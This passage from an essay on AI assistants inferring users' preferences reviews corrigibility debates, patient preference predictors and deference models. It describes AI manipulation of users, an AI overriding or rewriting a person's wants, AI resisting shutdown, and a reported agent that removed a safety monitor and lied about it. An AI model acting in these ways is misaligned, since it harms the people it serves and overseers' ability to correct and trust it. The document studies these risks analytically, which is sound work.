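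*Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* (Song, Manatunga and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these trials, with 426 pairs. Trained clinic staff led a structured conversation that usually took about an hour. Among pairs with results two weeks later, 61.0 per cent of those who had the conversation agreed on the goals of care in both of two scenarios, compared with 50.3 per cent of those who received usual care. However, 49 of the 231 pairs in the conversation group had no result at two weeks, against 8 of 195 in the other group. If all the missing pairs had disagreed, agreement would have been about 48 per cent in both groups. That is an extreme assumption, but the gap in follow-up makes the benefit less certain. Two answers of "I am not sure" also counted as disagreement, so part of the gain may have come from people making up their minds.

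Surrogates may also base their decisions on something other than a prediction of what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some surrogates understand their partner's wishes but will accept more or less risk than their partner would. If an assistant relied on Dana's family to learn what she wants, their answers would partly reflect what they want for her.

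### Predicting a patient's choice from data

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) next asked, in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, whether a simple rule could predict a patient's choices as well as a relative. They took the rule from surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuses it. Across the scenarios they could compare, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time without using any information about the individual patient, while surrogates who knew the patient were right 78.4 per cent of the time. The surrogates probably beat their usual 68 per cent because these scenarios were easier than average.

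Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea by proposing a Patient Preference Predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of people with similar characteristics. Critics objected that a guess based on someone's age, sex and religion, even if accurate, does not take account of the person's own reasons. In response, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's writing and other records.

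Nobody has yet built and fully tested that system. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a simpler one, built from survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland, that predicts whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, a second on data that hospitals usually hold, and a third on richer personal information. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time. How good that is depends on how evenly the answers split, because if 65 per cent of people wanted resuscitation, predicting it for everyone would already be right 65 per cent of the time.

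Starke and Jox, two of the people behind this system, had earlier argued in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that the digital twins in the personalised proposal don't respect a patient's autonomy, because they can't understand the personal reasoning behind a preference. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that this depends on what "understanding" means, and that people don't always reach their preferences by reasoning.

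Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's messages reveal what she wanted, her family can read them and will see more context than a model's answer preserves, and that if they don't, the model can only produce something plausible from what people in general want. The first claim is less convincing when the evidence lies in thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. But even then, a program could find the relevant passages and show them to the family without stating what the patient would have chosen.

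Tests of language models as stand-ins for particular people have had mixed results. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which models built from interviews matched people's survey answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In one consumer-choice experiment reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins predicted individual choices less than 60 per cent of the time. Unlike the real participants, the twins also failed to show the attraction effect, in which people become keener on an option when someone adds a similar but worse one.

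Most people would call the attraction effect a bias, so the twins arguably left out an error, though nobody had decided that they should. A predictor of medical choices might also drop some of a patient's biases and keep others by accident, and one couldn't tell which from its overall accuracy.

Records of past treatment are also hard to interpret. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences. Suppose a patient would have refused such an order because she expected doctors to give up on her too soon. Her belief may be false at this hospital, or it may be a reasonable lesson from experience, so a predictor could be wrong either to copy her choice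 or to correct it.

Surrogates have mixed views on using patient preference predictors. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but many wanted surrogates to keep control of the decision. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they decide based on the patient's best interests, and predicting what a patient would choose doesn't establish what is best for that patient.

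### What would count as a correct prediction

Every accuracy figure here depends on a competent person's answer about an imaginary situation. Earp and colleagues explain that researchers can't do much better, because an incapacitated patient can't confirm a prediction. If she recovers, her illness may have changed her so much that her answer no longer shows what she would have said before. The paper recommends comparing all methods on the same hypothetical questions and, where possible, studying people shortly before they lose capacity.

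People also change their answers. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

If the changes are random slips around a settled view, they limit how accurate any predictor can appear. Suppose each answer to a yes-or-no question matches the patient's settled view with probability q. Two separate answers then agree with probability

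q² + (1 − q)².

If patients repeat their answer 70 per cent of the time, q, the chance that a single answer matches the patient's settled view, is about 0.82. Even a predictor that always gave the settled view would therefore match a single answer only 82 per cent of the time, so a score of 68 per cent is better than it looks. But this calculation assumes that patients have a settled view, and the 82 per cent is meaningless if they construct their preferences when someone asks.

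Shared mistakes distort this kind of test more than random ones do. Healthy people often expect life with a serious disability to be worse than people who have the disability report. Suppose Martin said at 60 that he would refuse dialysis, but after a month of it would have wanted to continue. The test would count a forecast of his first answer as correct and a forecast of his later view as wrong, although the second forecast may serve him better. If many patients misjudge dialysis in the same way, developers who choose the highest-scoring predictor will favor one that repeats their mistake.

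Designers therefore have to choose whether to predict what the patient would have said unprompted, after a doctor's explanation, or after living with the result. That choice is an error model, and designers can't make it by comparing accuracy, because a system could in principle predict any one of these answers perfectly. The choice is narrower than premise 5 suggests, since the patient herself might have given any of the three answers, and none requires designers to decide how a life should end.

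## Whether asking and deferring can replace an error model

A surrogate has to imagine what the patient would have said, but Dana's assistant can ask her. If it asked her about dinner, told her what it was doing and let her change its plans, it might never have to work out which of her choices are mistakes. This is the main reply to premises 1 and 2. An assistant that leaves decisions to its principal rarely departs from what she says, so it has less use for an error model.

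### A preference for staying in control

The reply depends on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to keep its principal informed and in control, and to accept correction. Researchers proposed it as a goal for very capable AI in 2014, according to *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website. LessWrong's wiki entry *Corrigibility* (2025) describes a basic form, in which an AI doesn't interfere when people try to correct it or fix mistakes they made in building it. In a stronger form, the AI would help them, for example by rebuilding a broken shutdown button.

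Nayebi (2026) considers corrigibility a more "universally neutral" target than the whole of human morality. People who disagree about how to live could still agree that an AI should stop when told to. But whoever controls a corrigible AI also decides what counts as a mistake in its behavior, and some critics think that is reason enough not to build one.

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses the term "corrigibility" broadly. He wants an AI that helps him find and fix errors in its design, stay informed about its behaviour, clarify his preferences and keep control of his resources. He expects this from an "act-based" agent, which serves a person's short-term preferences, including preferences about how the agent itself behaves. Most people want their assistant to tell them the truth and to stop when they press the off button, so an agent that served those preferences would do both, and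 would need no further reason to stop.

Such an agent has to know something about Dana, but Christiano thinks this knowledge is easy to get. The agent could predict how she would answer "How happy would you be if I did this?" and avoid plans she would reject. It can predict that she would object to a lie about the price of vegetables without knowing whether she really prefers cooking to noodles. Arbital's *Act based agents*, also by Christiano, argues that even "the vaguest understanding of humans" is enough to guess that a user wouldn't approve of being killed.

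The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that such judgments seem easy only from a human point of view. Christiano disagreed because he thinks judging whether a plan would mislead someone is objectively easier than inventing a clever deception, so an AI capable of the deception should also be able to predict that the person would object.

This approach avoids the unidentifiability theorem by having the assistant predict Dana's answers to questions rather than what she wants. Her behaviour can't show what she wants, but it includes her answers, so the assistant can check its predictions by asking her. However, an answer she gives at seven in the evening can be as mistaken as an order she gives then. An assistant that acts on her answers assumes either that they are correct or that any mistakes in them are hers to make.

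### Why roughly right might be enough

Christiano also argues that a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible. Suppose Dana's assistant wrongly believes that she always wants the cheapest ingredients. If its goal is to do what she wants, it will learn from her complaints and start buying better ingredients, whereas an assistant whose goal is to buy cheap ingredients would treat her complaints as an obstacle. Even an assistant that understands her preferences poorly can tell that she would like it to understand them better. If it helped design its successor, it would try to give the successor her preferences instead of its own distorted version of them.

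In mathematics, a basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. Christiano thinks corrigibility has a broad basin, so an AI that starts out slightly off would move back toward corrigibility. On a more pessimistic view of alignment, any error leads to failure. If Christiano is right, designers only have to start the AI close enough, even if they don't get its values exactly right.

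He calls this picture simplified and "not at all formal". He accepts that some small changes to an AI's mind would take the AI out of the ravine, and that an AI which learns corrigibility through training might not apply it reliably. He gives only about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility which people could state in advance and which would be important for analysing AI systems.

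The claim also depends on the assistant recognizing corrections. If it believes that Dana's evening complaints are lapses, it will discount them, and further complaints may only increase its confidence that she is unreliable at that hour. It therefore has to be roughly right from the start about which objections count. This is easy when she complains about limp carrots but much harder when she complains at seven that there are no noodles, because the assistant then has to decide whether to trust her at seven, which it was trying to avoid.

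### The valet and the billionaire

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, tests the idea on a human helper. An ageing billionaire, deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews, asks his valet to bring the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could change the will by putting flattering or unflattering pictures of one grandnephew on top.

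A valet who wanted to keep the billionaire in control would choose a representative selection of photographs or, better still, ask what the billionaire cares about and choose photographs relevant to that. This seems right, although "representative" can mean more than one thing. If the albums contain 400 pictures of one grandnephew and 40 of another, the valet could show them in that proportion or show equal numbers of each.

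Armstrong then makes the case harder. The billionaire says he cares only whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, but the valet knows that the old man also values flattery. He would admit this if gently coaxed. Should the valet coax him? If the valet doesn't, should he still include photographs that show who flattered the old man? And what if the valet could get him to admit it only by using conversational techniques that most people would call manipulative?

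In another version, the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime. He underestimates how far his mind has declined, and he is badly wrong about what he used to be like. The valet could try to serve him as he is now, as he used to be, or as he imagines he used to be. Substituted judgment raises similar problems, except that this man can still speak and may object to the valet's conclusion.

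Finally, suppose the billionaire wants to leave the money to a good charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could stress administrative costs, tell moving stories, or direct him towards health, animals or economic development. Each approach fits his half-formed values, but they could lead him to different final ones. Telling the valet to respect the billionaire's values doesn't help much, because the lessons will partly create those values.

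Armstrong thinks an AI could learn to avoid obvious abuses, such as threats, tricks and slanted information. But if it could talk anyone into anything in an hour's pleasant conversation, a list of forbidden methods would achieve little. The AI would have to compare what the person ends up believing and valuing with an idealized version of what they should believe and value. He therefore concludes that strong, long-term corrigibility requires the AI to work out human values, and that doing so matters more as its decisions become more powerful and far-reaching.

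He allows some exceptions. The AI might need only a range of acceptable outcomes, or it might know that the right answer depends on the contents of a locked safe without knowing what is inside. Even then, he thinks, the AI would have done almost all the work of finding the right answer.

He also claims that corrigibility adds little once the AI knows the person's values, which is less convincing. Even a valet who knew which charity was best could have a reason to let the billionaire choose it, because the billionaire's own choice would have an authority that the valet's prediction lacks. Martin's choice would have the same kind of authority over his sister's. Armstrong does see a use for more moderate forms of corrigibility. He compares them to training wheels, which could make AI advisers safer while people work out an adequate account of human values.

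### Honest influence

In the comments on Armstrong's essay, Christiano agreed that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely, but he thought a definition could be based on what the AI is trying to do rather than on outcomes. He wouldn't want his AI to make him value something without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation, so he would ask it, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it replied that it was trying to change his beliefs, he would tell it that it had misunderstood him, and it would stop.

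The AI might lie, but Christiano could ask related questions and look for inconsistencies, so the AI would have to invent more and more lies to keep up the deception. He thinks an AI that does this differs clearly from one that behaves corrigibly, so a definition based on such a test would have no blurry cases.

Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than he had seen, but he noted how easily true answers can mislead. An AI that was steering what the billionaire wrote in his will could truthfully say that it was trying to let him write it to the best of his abilities. The test also does little for the man who wants to learn about charities, because in that case the AI has to determine his preferences.

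Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, described an AI that would pass Christiano's test and still do harm. It openly tells its user that, as far as it understands moral philosophy, he probably ought to value something he doesn't. It offers to explain the main arguments for and against. Everything it says is honest, but it overrates certain kinds of argument, and its clear explanations also make them very persuasive. The user asks plenty of questions, finds nothing wrong, and adopts a mistaken value.

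Dai also asked whether a corrigible AI should obey the user as he was before the conversation or as he is now. In the first case, there is no basin of attraction, because nothing pushes the AI back towards the user's original values once he has changed his mind. In the second, the basin may exist, but the AI can move it. Christiano chose the current user. He accepted that the AI, the user and other influences could all change the user's values, and wanted the AI to change them only "in the way that the user wants."

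Dai doubted that this was enough. The AI might be slightly wrong about how the user wants his values to change, and small errors could compound. The user might also have only a vague idea of how he wants them to change, and then the AI's own tendencies would largely determine the result.

How far the errors move someone depends partly on whether they all push in the same direction. A walker who takes a hundred equal steps in one direction ends up a hundred steps from home, while one who takes them in random directions typically ends up about ten steps away. Armstrong expected his own techniques, at best, to turn an AI's manipulation into a random walk of this kind. That would be a large improvement, but the person would still tend to drift away from where they started.

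Christiano saw value drift as a separate and less urgent problem. He suggested that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries may have done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they wouldn't have endorsed. He also didn't expect AI to remove the possibility of moral error. Dai didn't think he was asking for that. He wanted an AI as good at moral philosophy as at science and persuasion.

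Rohin Shah defended corrigibility by appealing to the AI's motives. He thought almost anything the AI told the billionaire about charities could be corrigible if it had no ulterior motive. Stressing administrative costs would be incorrigible if the AI did it because those costs made charities easier for it to evaluate, but corrigible if it did it because it had noticed that the billionaire was frugal. Ideally, the AI would list the considerations that might persuade the billionaire and ask which kind of persuasion he would endorse.

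This is a good answer if the question is whether the AI is intent-aligned, since that depends on what it is trying to do. But two valets with equally good motives could lead the billionaire to different charities, one because he noticed the man's frugality and the other because he noticed that pictures of sick children move him. Asking the billionaire which approach he prefers would help, though his answer may depend on how a valet describes the two. Good motives can keep the valets from steering him towards a hidden goal, but they don't determine what he will come to value.

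### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses deference mathematically. In its main model, a person knows what she wants and repeatedly orders a robot to act. The robot doesn't know what she wants, so it treats her orders as evidence. It can obey each order or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as price and healthiness, and the robot tries to infer the weights.

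The person is noisily rational in her orders, so she usually asks for good actions but sometimes slips. Suppose Dana has ordered oat milk nine times and now orders cow's milk. If each order shifts the odds by a factor of e² toward the milk she names, as in the earlier example of noisy rationality, a robot that began with even odds now puts the odds that she prefers oat milk at about nine million to one. It treats the latest order as a slip and buys oat milk.

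Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because it can always choose to obey and does something else only when it expects a better result. The best robot always obeys a perfectly rational person, but if she is less than perfectly rational, it eventually follows only the orders that call for the best available action. The less rational she is, the more the robot can eventually gain for her, though it takes longer to learn what she wants from noisier orders.

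Dana may have ordered cow's milk because a friend is coming to stay. A robot whose model doesn't include guests will overrule this correct order. When Milli and colleagues removed relevant features from the robot's model in simulations, it disobeyed more than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than if it had always obeyed.

A robot that scores options on too few features can't account for some orders. Suppose it scores three restaurants only on price and distance. The first is cheap and near, the third is expensive and far away, and the second is halfway between them on both counts. However the robot weights price and distance, the second restaurant's score is the average of the other two, so it can never be the single best choice. If Dana orders from it because her cousin works there, the robot can't recognize her order as the right one.

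Irrelevant features did much less harm. They gave the robot more ways to explain an order as sensible, so it obeyed more often than it should have, but it still did better than it would have by obeying blindly.

| What is wrong with the robot's model | Effect on obedience | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Falls until the robot obeys only the best orders | Better off than with blind obedience |
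| It includes features that don't matter to her | Too obedient | Still better off |
| It leaves out features that matter to her | Not obedient enough | Possibly worse off |

Whether the robot obeys also depends on how it learns. A Bayesian robot starts with some idea of which preferences are likely, and may disobey the first order. Milli and colleagues preferred a simpler robot that adopts whatever preferences make the orders so far most probable. With a minor technical restriction, this robot follows the first order if any preferences would make that order the best one. Its actions also don't change if it is wrong about how error-prone the person is.

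This suggested a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it could have made sense of each one on its own. If it often couldn't, its model is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the robot's performance when features were missing and made no difference when none were.

Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This is sensible advice for Dana's assistant, but the assistant still needs an error model. The theorems assume one, noisy rationality, under which the assistant still can't treat either of Dana's regular orders as a slip.

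### Whether her answer is worth having

An assistant could ask about the order for cow's milk instead of silently overruling it. One line of research tries to give AI systems an incentive to ask. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) summarizes the approach. Designers make the AI uncertain about what people want and have it believe that its human supervisor knows better, so its best move is to let the supervisor decide.

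How much the AI gains by asking depends on how far it trusts the answer. Suppose buying vegetables would be worth 1 to Dana if it is right for her and −1 if it is wrong, and that doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant thinks it is right with probability q. If it acts alone, it expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. If it asks, and Dana makes the correct decision with probability r, it expects

qr − (1 − q)(1 − r) = q + r − 1.

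Asking is better than acting alone only when r is greater than q. With q at 70 per cent, acting alone is worth 0.4. If the assistant thinks Dana is right 80 per cent of the time, asking is worth 0.5, and it will ask. If it thinks she is right only 60 per cent of the time, asking is worth 0.3, and it will act alone.

An assistant that defers for this reason therefore needs to estimate r, how often Dana is right, and that requires a standard for what is right. The calculation can also become less predictable with several AIs. Dable-Heath and colleagues modelled two AIs that could each ask a person for guidance, and found situations in which one AI became more inclined to ask as the person became less rational.

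### Taking control of an irrational person

In an appendix to their paper on unidentifiability, Armstrong and Mindermann draw what they call a "darker" lesson from Milli and colleagues' work. A robot that cares only about satisfying a person's preferences would do best to take control away from her if she often acts against them.

They imagine an AI that decides once, at the start, whether to leave a person alone or override her. If it overrides her, she will from then on perfectly pursue whatever reward function the AI selects. Overriding could mean anything from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. Suppose Dana really wants to cook both in the morning and in the evening. Left alone, she cooks in the morning and orders takeaway at night, and scores 1 − 1 = 0. If the AI makes her pursue home cooking perfectly, she scores 2, so an AI that maximizes her score will override her.

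Even a perfectly rational person isn't safe, because the AI could give her new wants that are easier to satisfy. Let ε be the probability that the new wants would count as her real ones. Suppose the best she can achieve is worth 6 by her existing wants. The AI could make her long to watch the same film every day, which would be worth 100 by her new wants and 5 by her old ones. Overriding her is then worth 100ε + 5(1 − ε) on average, which is more than 6 if ε is above 1/95, or about 1 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward makes up for its tiny probability.

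A rule against overriding someone's reward function needs a definition of overriding, and her behaviour afterwards can't show whether she now wants to watch the film or the AI is forcing her to. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding in terms of regret. An AI overrides someone's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour falls far short of what that reward function recommends. This definition has no natural baseline, so an AI also overrides her reward function if it fails to help her become perfectly rational. They acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

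Christiano's approach is meant to protect something like self-determination. Dana wants to run her own life, and if doing so is worth more than 2 to her, the AI makes her worse off by taking over. But an AI that weighs control against cooking has to know how much each is worth to her, and her behaviour can't show this. If she resists, she may value control highly, or her resistance may be one more mistake. Christiano's agent goes by what she would say about the plan now, which would almost certainly be no, and doesn't try to find out why she resists.

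He also warns against an AI that leaves people in control only because this serves its estimate of their long-term values. A slight error in that estimate could make them and the AI adversaries. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, would go further and make corrigibility an AI's only goal, because other goals can give it reasons to resist shutdown. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Harms noted that essentially no empirical work on this proposal had followed, so there is little evidence about whether it would succeed.

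### Whose approval counts

If an AI tries to win a person's approval, it may manipulate her into giving it. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) describes a possible solution that Abram Demski had discussed in 2018. The AI evaluates each plan by what the person would think of it now, before the plan has had any effect on her. A plan to brainwash Dana might leave her delighted, but it would horrify her today, so the AI would reject it.

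Byrnes is sceptical of IDA, the training method that Christiano had hoped would produce such agents, but he thinks the idea behind it may be sound because people sometimes behave this way. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval but doesn't want to trick Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. The trick might well work, but as soon as Alex thinks of it, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it.

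Byrnes describes two unsolved problems. First, a person considers millions of plans a year in ordinary life, so nobody could check all of a powerful AI's plans. The AI would need a learned substitute for the person, and the substitute might come to differ from her. Second, she can't judge plans she doesn't understand, such as a proposal in some future science. Byrnes doesn't know whether these problems can be solved. They matter less for groceries, since Dana can understand a plan to buy leeks.

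But judging plans by Dana's present opinion gives different results at different times of day. Suppose the assistant considers blocking the takeaway app until midnight. Dana would approve at eight in the morning but object at seven in the evening, when she might approve of cancelling tomorrow's vegetables instead. The rule prevents the assistant from manufacturing her consent, but it lets the opinion she holds when the assistant makes its plans bind her later, even if she has changed her mind.

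Abram Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) is about which opinions an AI should trust. Demski imagines an AI that trusts all its future beliefs completely, however it comes to hold them. If it predicts that people will tell it tomorrow that it should have shut down today, it shuts down today, which seems admirably corrigible. But it may also manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, because it treats their approval as a good reason to manipulate them.

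Demski would therefore train the AI to give weight only to legitimate feedback, which excludes anything it obtained by manipulating people or taking over the channel they use to correct it. He also points out that people don't fully trust their own judgment when they are drunk, dreaming or exhausted. A contract that someone signs while drunk, for example, may be unenforceable.

If exhaustion makes feedback illegitimate, Dana's morning plan takes precedence, although her tiredness at seven may be a good reason not to cook. A rule about which feedback is legitimate is an error model for feedback, and designers can't infer it from her behaviour, just as they couldn't infer an error model for her dinner choices. Demski suspects that legitimacy is as complex as human values and expects AIs to learn it gradually by working with people.

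He hopes that legitimacy, like corrigibility, has a basin of attraction, but he thinks the argument for one needs a measure of how close an AI is to the ideal. An AI that avoids most kinds of manipulation but misses a few could still cause a catastrophe, so "close" can't just mean avoiding most kinds. One commenter doubted that there is a basin, because people hold conflicting ideas about how to resolve their internal conflicts, and an AI that starts from slightly different versions of those ideas might reach very different results. Another commenter expected a basin more robust than the one for corrigibility, but still wanted researchers to understand it before relying on it.

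### Two orders from Dana

The strictest way to defer is to carry out each instruction as it arrives. An assistant that did this would need no error model, so premise 2 wouldn't apply to it. But like a perfect copy of Dana, it couldn't improve on what she already does.

Strict obedience stops working when one instruction tells the assistant to ignore another. Suppose Dana tells her assistant at breakfast, "Don't order takeaway tonight, even if I ask you to." At seven she asks it to order takeaway. The assistant can't obey both instructions, so it needs a rule for choosing between them.

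| Rule | Who decides at seven | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest instruction | Evening Dana | She may always change her mind |
| Obey an instruction that anticipates the later one | Morning Dana | She may bind herself in advance |
| Ask her again | Evening Dana, if it asks at seven | Her present answer settles the matter |
| Follow a procedure she has chosen | Whoever the procedure names | She was in a fit state to choose it |

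In his work on instruction-following, Herd tends to favor the latest instruction. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he describes the target as "what this specific human says they want right now." To stop an AI from resisting shutdown in order to finish a task, he suggests that it rank shutting down on request first, staying open to new instructions second, and carrying out the latest instruction third. He admits that this feels like a "clumsy hack", but thinks developers might well try it. With this ranking, evening Dana could cancel the breakfast order, because the AI would put staying open to new instructions above finishing the old one.

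That is a good safety rule for a powerful AI, because a person who can't reverse an earlier instruction is no longer in control. It works less well for someone who wants help keeping a resolution. If she asks a friend to hide the takeaway menu, and the friend hands it over as soon as she asks for it, the friend hasn't helped her much.

Herd also recommends that the AI "do what I mean and check", which includes predicting the likely results of major requests before carrying them out. At breakfast, the assistant could warn Dana that she will probably ask for noodles tonight, and ask what it should do then. To do this, it needs only a prediction, which her past behaviour supports very well. She might tell it to refuse at first but give in if she asks again after twenty minutes.

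Her answer gives the assistant a rule about error, which is to ignore a craving that passes within twenty minutes. The assistant's designers have to decide only that she may make such rules, when she may change them, and what to do if she was drunk or under pressure when she made one. The assistant doesn't have to believe that cooking is what she truly wants, or that people ought to cook. The designers' decisions are normative assumptions, so premise 4 still holds, but these assumptions are much weaker than premise 5 requires.

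The timing problem that Bernheim and Rangel pointed out remains, because a rule Dana makes at breakfast will probably favour what she wants at breakfast. But she can try the rule for a month and see how she likes it. If she resents it every evening, she can change the waiting time to five minutes or drop the rule, having lost little more than a few dinners. The billionaire can't test his will this way, because he won't be alive to see its effects.

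## Whether language models already have the judgment that is needed

An assistant that lets Dana set its rules still needs some judgment of its own. It has to recognize that she may welcome a reminder of her plan but not a lock on her phone, and that perhaps it shouldn't obey a rule she made while drunk. According to premise 5, judgments like these add up to something comparable to full value alignment. That would be a serious problem if engineers had to write them all down. But developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models seem to pick up many such judgments from it.

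### How much a safe AI has to know

In 2021 Armstrong defended a strong version of premise 5 against Shah and Byrnes. He argued against the plan of first building a powerful AI that can do any task safely and then giving it human values. Yudkowsky had proposed testing such an AI by asking it to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without killing everyone as a side effect.

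Armstrong thinks an AI could pass this test only if it already had human values. A very capable AI can't avoid affecting the world, so it has to keep its effects small and harmless, and what counts as small or harmless depends on what people care about. If the AI measured its effects by the mass it displaced, for example, a slight change in the planets' orbits a billion years from now would count as enormous, and the death of every human as trivial. Armstrong concludes that an AI able to weigh its effects safely would know so much about human preferences that its designers might as well align it fully.

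Shah agreed that any safe AI will contain some information about human values, but he thought this showed very little. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, already contained a great deal of such information, possibly more than Shah knew himself. He thought an AI should do what a well-motivated personal assistant would do. If its actions will determine which of two new AI designs somebody deploys, it should explain both to its principal and ask which she prefers. If it can predict that her answer will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask how she would like to be asked. If that fails too, it can choose at random or take an average. In Dana's case, the AI might end up making a random choice about a bag of vegetables, which would do little harm.

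Byrnes compared two requests that a woman named Alice might make of a new assistant. In the first, she asks for as much help as possible, provided the assistant is very sure to avoid anything she would consider catastrophic and does nothing when in doubt. In the second, she asks the assistant to distil her preferences into a formula and maximize it in every situation, however bizarre. Byrnes thinks a careful person could do the first by watching Alice and asking many questions, but the second is far harder, and a single misunderstanding could be disastrous.

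In a follow-up, *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, Armstrong answered them both. He worried that under Byrnes's proposal an AI could do ordinary-looking things by extraordinary means, such as making an explanatory video that looks normal but has a colour scheme that happens to hypnotize the one person watching. Byrnes replied that this would be a danger if people graded the AI's behaviour, because the AI might learn only to look acceptable. In his design, the AI would instead learn the human concept of being helpful and following norms, and compare its whole plan, as the AI itself understands it, with that concept. It would know that its video worked by hypnosis, and would drop the plan.

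Armstrong objected that Shah's assistant has to know which questions are worth asking. Asking "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" usually wastes the principal's time, but not when a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. One commenter thought a well-meaning Alice could help even an alien, since she would start by learning how it thinks and would be very cautious until she had. Armstrong doubted this, because without some understanding of the alien's mind she would only project human assumptions onto it.

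He also wrote that everyone in the discussion agreed that an AI can be aligned without knowing all of human values, as long as it knows enough "structural assumptions" to work out the rest when it needs to. That is a large concession for anyone defending premise 5. The participants still disagreed about whether an AI could learn those assumptions by asking people questions, or would need them already in order to ask well.

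### Information, effort and the harm from small errors

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "how much of human values". It can refer to the information an AI needs, the effort its designers must make to get it to act on that information, or the harm if it gets something slightly wrong. An argument about one doesn't apply to the others.

Armstrong is most convincing about how much information an assistant needs. To shop for Dana, it should know about tiredness, guilt, food waste, money, and how people feel when someone reminds them of their resolutions. But Shah's reply is also right, because a language model knows most of this before anyone asks it to shop.

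Byrnes mainly argues that teaching an AI widely accepted norms would take much less effort than capturing one particular person with all her idiosyncrasies. He suspected that Armstrong pictured a very long list of things Alice cares about, such as keeping all her teeth and having a pretty view from her window, with each item adding to the designers' work. On that picture, if avoiding harm took 10,000 items and a complete account of Alice took 10,500, the designers might as well finish the list. Byrnes thinks the work doesn't grow this way. He thinks an AI that watched enough YouTube videos could form a decent concept of what people widely accept. More complicated norms would require more videos, but making the AI want to follow them would be no harder.

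A fixed amount of effort can still be large. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a safety monitor and later lied about it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The agent probably had the information that people object to this.

The harm from a small error depends on what the AI does with its judgments. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that if an AI optimizes extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term values, the result could be roughly worthless to people. He would therefore avoid building that kind of AI and aim for one that follows instructions safely. The most important motives for this are those that make the AI refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. These motives can be imperfect or strange as long as they produce safe behaviour in the situations the AI actually meets.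 Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they misread some pictures that would never fool a person.

Suppose 1 per cent of possible plans are unacceptable, and an AI's judgment of what is acceptable wrongly approves 1 per cent of those. If the AI takes the first ordinary plan that passes, the chance that the plan is unacceptable is about 1 in 10,000. But if it uses the same judgment, with the same accuracy, while searching a million plans for the one with the best results, about 100 unacceptable plans will pass. Some of these may have the best expected results because they break a rule the check missed, in which case the AI will choose one of them.

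| | Careful assistant to one person | AI trusted to pursue human values alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information it needs | Ordinary norms, and enough about the person to know when to ask | What people value in every situation, including bizarre ones |
| Effort to instil it | The same however complex the norms are, if Byrnes is right | Much greater, according to Byrnes |
| Harm if it is slightly wrong | Usually a bad purchase or an unnecessary question | Possibly the loss of almost everything people value |

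Premise 5 compares the two columns, which are close only in the first row. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, doesn't think the left-hand column is safe at every level of ability. An AI that is forbidden one route to its goal might look for the nearest route that nobody has forbidden. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien motives. But an AI that orders groceries has few ways to cause a disaster.

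### What models learn from human writing

We can't tell from Dana's behaviour which of her choices are mistakes, but people have written a lot about choices like hers. Diaries, novels and advice columns often describe someone as giving in, coming to their senses or finally admitting what they wanted. A model that learns to predict such writing learns when people use these descriptions.

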